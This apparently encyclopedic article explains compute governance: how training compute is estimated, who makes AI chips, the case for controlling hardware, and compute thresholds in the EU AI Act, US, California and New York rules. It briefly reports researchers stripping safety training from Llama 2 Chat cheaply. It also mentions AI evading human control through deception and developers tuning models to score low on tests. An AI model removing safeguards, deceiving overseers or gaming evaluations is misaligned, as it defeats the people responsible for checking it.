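# Controls on computing power for AI, and effective altruists' advocacy for them

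## Computing power and how it is measured

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling, counting or tracking the computing power that advanced AI models need. People in the field call computing power "compute", and use the word for both the chips and the calculations that run on them. Proposals range from a duty to report large training runs to the government, to limits on who may buy the best chips, to a worldwide cap on the compute used for any single model. Some are already law. Many of the proposals' advocates and some of their funding come from the effective altruism movement. Critics dispute both the controls and the movement's role in promoting them.

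Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and reasoning. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many adherents later turned to AI because they believe advanced systems could well destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to keep them obedient to human instructions and values. People who rank causes by how many lives a donation might save give high priority to a danger that threatens everyone alive.

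### Training a model and using it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs a developer needs to make an AI model. Data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Compute runs the algorithms. All three inputs require skilled people. Compute is the only one that consists of physical equipment, which has to be delivered and supplied with electricity.

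The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set how strongly each part of a neural network influences the next. During training, software feeds the network a stretch of text and has it guess each next token (a word or part of one). The software then measures how wrong the guesses were and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved them. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first and longest stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers then refine the model on narrower material and reward good answers. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

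Inference happens after training, when someone types a question and the finished model answers it. The model's parameters no longer change, so the developer pays for training once and then runs the model as often as customers ask.

Both jobs need AI chips, meaning high-end data-centre processors for AI work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010 to 2012 because training, like drawing images, consists of many simple calculations that can run at the same time. One chip is far too slow for a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as a single system. The chips are usually in one building because they constantly exchange results, and distance slows them down.

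### Counting the operations

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations per second. Papers often write "FLOPs" for either, so readers can confuse an amount of computation with a speed. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second) when it works with 16-bit numbers.

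For language models there is a standard estimate of the total, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes as the common approximation:

**C = 6ND**

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token.

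Take Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta gives the same figure for its training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and it is nearly four times the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act. A single H100 running continuously at peak speed would need about 1,200 years to perform that many operations.

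The formula leaves out the work of "attention", the part of the network that compares each token with the others in the same passage. That work grows with the length of the passage, but leaving it out made little difference for Llama, because most of the training passages were about 8,000 tokens long and only around 5 per cent of the training involved passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate with a detailed calculation, which came to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 per cent.

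Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many parameters as a dense model, but only a tenth of them active for each token, takes about as much computing power to train on the same text.

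The formula also implies that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model only by using less text. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that applies the same formula to a range of models, estimates that training Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/22 of Llama's total.

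Developers pay for more compute because the returns have been unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of its parameters, data and compute. On the fitted exponent for data, 0.095, doubling the text lowers the loss by only about 6 per cent, provided that nothing else limits the model. Because each gain requires such a large increase in inputs, developers keep making their training runs bigger. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable at a given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its summary of the data lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirteen times Llama's total.

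An outsider who knows neither N nor D can instead estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved in practice. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1-405B. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for a leading model. They report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most even when the analyst has to guess some of the inputs. They prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it does not require companies to reveal a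 model's design or the size of its dataset.

An estimate for one finished model does not cover all the computing power its developer used to produce it. Teams also test ideas on smaller models, abandon some runs and repeat others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

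### The cost of an answer

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. For Llama 3.1-405B that is 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP, so a 500-token answer of a few paragraphs takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. One H100 at peak speed could do that in under half a second. Training the model took as much compute as generating more than 90 billion such answers.

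Each answer takes little compute, but together they can take more than training did. Training takes 6N operations per token and inference takes 2N, so inference overtakes training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about 47 trillion for Llama. A service with a billion users, each requesting one 500-token answer a day, would reach that total in about three months. Companies that spend heavily on training therefore still need many chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which has around a billion users, used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

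The computing power needed to produce an answer is also no longer fixed by the model. "Reasoning" systems write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, and each step adds tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in AI to this extra computing at the time of use and to better post-training, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training.

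### Open-weight models

Training produces a file of the model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send questions to the model, as OpenAI does with its leading models, or publish the file, as Meta did with Llama.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release such models, defines them similarly. People often call them "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private. In spring 2025, they made up more than half of the commercially available general-purpose models on which others build, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

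Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of original training. They need only enough chips for inference, or for a modest round of further training on their own data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says open weights have large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also says that a developer cannot recall the weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that they can use the model without anyone monitoring them.

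### Who makes the chips and who holds them

The argument for regulating AI through its hardware starts with the chips, which cannot be copied as easily as files and which very few companies can make.

Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a trade-press summary of Epoch AI's estimates. AMD and China's Huawei are the other large designers. These firms pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make their chips, usually Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry.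 These shares cover all chips, including phone processors, so they are only a rough guide to who makes AI chips.

The foundries in turn depend on a single supplier for their most important machine. Lithography systems print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths produce finer patterns. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for their most intricate layers. ASML, a Dutch company, describes itself in its *Strategic report* for 2025 as the world's only manufacturer of EUV systems. The industry also cannot expand quickly when demand jumps. ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and a foundry can take up to six months to turn a wafer into finished chips.

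Adding up the world's AI chips requires a common unit, since a new chip may be as fast as several old ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. These speeds are theoretical, and real performance can differ. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

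Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they need from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

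The largest single sites have grown just as fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed above, a cluster of that size could train Llama 3.1-405B in about a day and a half.

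## The general case for governing AI through computing power

The fullest statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware is a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, a research non-profit in Oxford), several Cambridge institutes and elsewhere, and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They argue that the most capable AI models need enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies supply and which governments can find, withhold and count more easily than anything else that goes into a model. They also argue that the gravest new dangers will probably appear first in the most capable models, so a government that watches large concentrations of chips can get early warning and, if necessary, act before anyone releases the model.

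OpenAI had an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI developers. Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors raise this problem themselves in their summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and call readers' suspicion healthy.

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that hardware gives policymakers something tangible to act on, because its production is more centralised than that of software or data and regulators can monitor it more easily. He also warned that this advantage might not last, because researchers were working on methods that learn from a few examples or carry knowledge over from one task to another. These might reduce the need for computing power, and anyone who feared losing access to chips would have an extra reason to develop these methods.

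*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a set of proposals for checking developers' claims about their systems, noted that experts disagreed about how far AI progress depended on computing power. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treated the dependence as settled, at least for the time being, and examined how governments could verify that large training runs follow agreed rules.

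### Why compute

Sastry and colleagues begin by noting that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Chips improved much more slowly. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, or grew by a factor of about 35 to 90 over the same period. Most of the remaining growth came from developers spending far more on chips. Access to chips also determined who could take part. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either already had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

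More compute lowers a model's loss predictably, but a specific skill can appear suddenly, at a model size nobody foresaw. Better methods also reduce every year the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so the argument for governing compute applies to whichever models are at the frontier at the time rather than to a fixed level of skill.

Talented researchers matter too, but governments cannot easily count talent, and in a free society they cannot ration it. Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model on four properties that would make each of them easier to govern. The ratings are the authors' own judgement:

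| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Outsiders can detect large concentrations of computing power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, like one that Amazon's cloud division announced, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American households. Meta's Prometheus site had nearly forty times as much computing power by May 2026. Buildings on this scale need permits and large power connections, and most are easy to find on satellite images. But the images do not show what the chips inside are being used for, and the authors accept that a determined government could put a data centre underground.

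Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them. A developer must own or rent chips, and the owner can cut off a renter at any time. A published algorithm is much harder to take back. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Excludability also suits companies that already own chips because, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, resources that are easy to meter and withhold tend to end up in private hands.

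Computing power can be quantified. Chips have known speeds and memory sizes, and anyone with access can count them, so legislators can write rules with numerical thresholds. The supply is also concentrated, and a government can reach nearly all of the supply of advanced chips through a handful of firms such as TSMC and ASML. A newcomer would need years and many billions of dollars to match these firms, so a secret factory making untraceable leading-edge chips is unlikely.

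*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists detectability, excludability and quantifiability as the usual reasons for regulating compute, but finds that existing policies assume hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

### Why act before release

Governments regulate most products by regulating how people sell and use them. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI too, but think these would fail in the worst cases, which is a reason to control chips as well. A finished model runs on so little hardware that nobody could find every copy. Criminals or foreign governments could also steal the weights of a model its developer keeps private, and they would not obey the rules.

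The damage may also be large even if few people use the model. Someone with a single copy might design a new pathogen and send the design around the world. A model with dangerous abilities could even cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customers use it. During training, by contrast, there are only a few places to watch.

The claim that such dangers will appear first at the frontier is based on the history of scaling. New general abilities have tended to arrive with the models that used the most compute, and developers with fewer chips have reached them later. Governments could use that delay to prepare. But this part of the case is a forecast of what future models might do, and a reader who doubts the danger has much less reason to accept the controls.

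### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues say that compute could strengthen three capacities of government, and they sketch four measures for each.

Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. Most developers rent their chips, so a list of data-centre owners would not identify them. Under one proposal, cloud companies would identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute and report them to a regulator. The companies already record chip-hours for billing. They can also often tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, because a cluster running inference for users constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage.

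Allocation means influencing who gets chips and what they use them for. Some forms are uncontroversial, such as giving university researchers cheap access to public computers. The "compute reserve" described in the paper is much more drastic. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and choose how fast to release them. In one example, the reserve reviews AI progress every six months, concludes that it has been somewhat too fast for society to adapt, fills half of each order and holds back the rest until at least the next review. The scheme would probably raise chip prices, and the chips in reserve would lose value as newer ones appeared. It would also let officials set the speed of an entire technical field, a power that, according to the paper, they could misuse in many ways.

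Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Under one proposal, a developer planning a large deployment would have to submit audit results before a cloud company could supply the compute, and the company would cut off access if the developer broke the rules. Web hosts already do something similar when they shut down illegal drug markets. The paper proposes that regulators, not cloud companies, set the conditions, because a cloud company earns money by granting access. Other enforcement ideas would build limits into the chips themselves, which the paper calls highly speculative.

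The authors did not jointly recommend any of these twelve measures. They say they differ widely over which, "if any", would be desirable, and that neither they nor their employers necessarily agree with every claim in the paper. Citing the paper as 19 experts' support for a compute reserve would therefore be wrong. Three of them published an article with a firmer title the following month, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, but they also wrote in it that "some things are better ungoverned" (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024).

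### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of compute governance often compare AI chips with uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the comparison most strongly, saying the goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

Sastry and colleagues compare uranium enrichment with AI development. Miners extract uranium ore, and enrichment plants turn the processed ore into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of varying ability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can monitor them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* draws a closer parallel between centrifuges and chips. The same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how engineers arrange them, and the same chips can train a harmless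 model or a harmful one.

Chips may even be easier to control at the source than nuclear goods. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. Many of the methods for tracking nuclear goods could also be used for chips, including serial numbers, inspections and records of each transfer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests continuous monitoring around chip factories to catch undeclared shipments. Sastry and colleagues partly credit nuclear controls for the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear terrorism, although North Korea built nuclear weapons despite them.

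One objection to governing AI through chips is that they have countless legitimate uses. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts them with uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. Tight control over chips would mean monitoring the people who use them. The essay's author, who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would detect only dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there was probably none, but still thinks some export controls and customer checks are justifiable. The objection is much stronger against a regime that covers every AI chip than against one that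 covers a few dozen giant clusters.

Unlike reactor fuel, chips also do not get used up, and a chip that has finished training one model can start on another the same day. Restrictions on new sales therefore leave all existing chips in operation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously verify how existing chips are used, and would require owners to switch them off where verification is not good enough. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium here, and Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are where the processing happens, not the material being processed. Old chips do fall behind new ones, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that countries would find it hard to stockpile state-of-the-art chips.

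Radioactivity helps customs officers find uranium at a border, but chips are not radioactive. Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the comparison. Someone who has the design of a nuclear bomb still needs to find uranium, but someone who downloads a model's weights can skip training, the stage that chip controls are best at catching.

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Nuclear technology has leaked too, so smuggling does not settle whether the comparison holds. It is harder to answer the article's other point, that the countries now dominating chipmaking may lose their lead and that controls give their rivals a stronger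 reason to catch up.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it for concepts, warnings or bold ideas, which don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. On her reading, Sastry and colleagues mainly borrow the logic of controlling a scarce physical input. That claim is weaker than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* and easier to defend.

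### Small models with dangerous abilities

Some dangerous models may need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed human experts after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, less than 1/380 of the number used to train Llama 3.1-405B. A similarly small model might one day help someone design a pathogen, and it might need to run only a few times. Small amounts of compute can also make a large model more dangerous. With $200 and a single GPU, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat, which then answered most requests for harmful information.

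A government could lower its threshold to catch small models, but it would then also catch many harmless models of the same size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to avoid this by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, but AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it.

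Sastry and colleagues largely accept the objection. They reply that controls on compute suit dangers that come from a small number of very large general models, and that governments need other tools for small specialised ones. They add that society could use the big clusters to develop defences, for example in biosecurity and cybersecurity, before dangerous small models become common. This would work only if a lead in computing power can produce effective defences in time. In biology that is far from certain, because a vaccine designed on a computer still has to go through trials and be manufactured.

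### The guardrails

Because controls on compute could also help a government spy on people or entrench its power, Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. Regulators should protect privacy, for instance by limiting identity checks to customers who buy large amounts of compute directly. They should use advance controls only where the harm could be too great for anyone to pay for afterwards. They should review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, since both go out of date quickly. The law should limit what regulators can demand, and provide for judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports. The controls should exclude small-scale computing and chips that are not for AI.

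This exclusion is the strongest answer to the worry about watching everyone who uses a computer. The authors estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and only about one in 400,000 of all chips. They also say that renting enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024, far more than any university laboratory could afford. The true figure was probably higher, because their own assumptions (an H100 working at 30 per cent of its peak speed for $5.60 an hour) imply about $520 million.

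The authors admit that the line between AI chips and consumer hardware could blur. A developer could in principle train a model on many linked gaming chips, and a determined one might accept the loss of performance. They write that if this became practical, governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute.

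## Legal duties triggered by training compute

The most moderate way to regulate AI through compute leaves everyone free to buy chips and train models. The law sets a number of operations, called a compute threshold, and a developer whose model takes more than that to train must notify the government, test the model or publish its safety plans. The United States had a compute threshold from October 2023 to January 2025. The European Union and California have them now, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

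### A first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard defence of these laws. It argues that training compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, but a bad one for deciding what to do about them. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is reliable, so the paper calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

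They conclude that legal duties should be lighter and easier to reverse when the measure that triggers them is cruder. A law can reasonably require a company that crosses a threshold to notify a regulator and test its model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the company needs. The law may also require some precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights from theft, if the company can drop them once they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says that compute thresholds should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions.

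A regulator could test models' capabilities directly instead of using compute as a first filter, but test results arrive late and cost more to produce. A company could also adjust its model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less capable. The number of users, another possible trigger, is unknown until after release. Companies know how much compute a training run will use in advance because they have to budget for tens of thousands of chips. A company could use less compute to stay under the threshold, but with the same methods it would get a weaker model, which the regulator would have less reason to scrutinize. The compute needed for a given ability falls steadily, which makes a fixed threshold less effective over time, but Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

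A compute threshold also spares small companies. Even at rental prices that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. Other fields use similar filters. The Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even though some of these platforms may be harmless.

The defence leaves open which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting every round would mean repeated paperwork. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold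 increase in training compute. Under the preamble to the EU's law, the total should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The EU's broader count looks like the better choice now that so much progress comes from post-training.

### One model under six rules

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is above the European threshold and below the American ones:

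| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Below |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Above |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Below |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Below |
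| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | 10^26 | In committee in September 2026 | Below |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | 10^25, plus a revenue or spending test | Company proposal, June 2026 | Above |

Llama would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the higher threshold. xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26, is above every general threshold in the table.

### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading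 human control through deception. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to write technical criteria, and it set compute thresholds to use in the meantime. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. The lower threshold for biological models did not apply to Llama, which Meta trained on general text.

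Under a separate hardware test, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if nobody was training a model on it. The machines had to be in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a reportable model.

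The order did not specify how precise the numbers in these operations had to be. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips would have reached the threshold if 8-bit operations counted. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama were too few at either precision.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it still showed that governments can administer reporting rules based on compute. But the order lasted less than fifteen months, and nobody tested how complete or accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something.

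### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, developers of all general-purpose models have some duties, including ones on copyright. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model over this threshold can try to persuade the European Commission that the model does not pose the risk.

Unless it succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. It must also notify the European Commission, which says this duty begins when a company knows that it is developing such a model.

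These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Its AI Office held technical discussions with developers, most of whom signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

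The Commission has few staff to use these powers. The responsible unit had 36, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 by 2030. The Commission has also proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare notes that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

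Llama 3.1-405B is above the threshold, but Meta released it in July 2024, before the duties began. The Act gives developers of such older models until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could change the threshold before then. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues recommended reviewing it regularly and raising it to 10^26, which would put Llama below the threshold in Europe too.

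### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. Anyone who trains a model with more computing power than that is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on the model's abilities and intended uses when releasing it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

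SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. It also protects employees who report certain risks. Legislators dropped a proposal for independent audits starting in 2030 while the bill was in the Assembly. The law therefore relies mainly on public disclosure. Each company writes its own safety plan, and the state can hold the company to it.

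New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

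The amended RAISE Act uses California's definition of a covered model, under which training compute determines whether a model counts as frontier. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments also define a "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, by revenue instead of compute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds that the law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a company cannot avoid it by training elsewhere.

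New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Llama 3.1-405B's training compute is below the threshold in both states, but Meta has duties in both for any model it trains with more than 10^26 operations.

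### The federal bills of 2026

Congress may replace the state laws before they have had much effect. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It developed out of the "Great American AI Act", a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June. Samp, Tobey and colleagues summarise that draft in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

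The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. It then sorts developers into three tiers by money, counting the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
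| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed body to assess risk continuously |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a frontier model, but only after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. This follows Heim and Koessler's principle fairly closely, since training compute determines whether the law covers a model, but suspending it requires evidence about the model itself. The Secretary could not suspend a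 model below the 10^26 threshold, however dangerous it proved.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold, and require them to consider doing so at least every two years, but only Congress could lower it. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. It may need to rise because cheaper chips bring ever smaller companies over it, or fall because better methods produce dangerous abilities with less compute. A stricter 2025 bill, described by Biometric Update, would have required Congress to approve any new definition. It would also have gone beyond a first filter by prohibiting developers from releasing covered models, including as open source, unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme.

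The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed the lower threshold in a framework published in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The article lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta among the developers covered. If Meta meets either financial test, Anthropic's framework would cover Llama 3.1-405B, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

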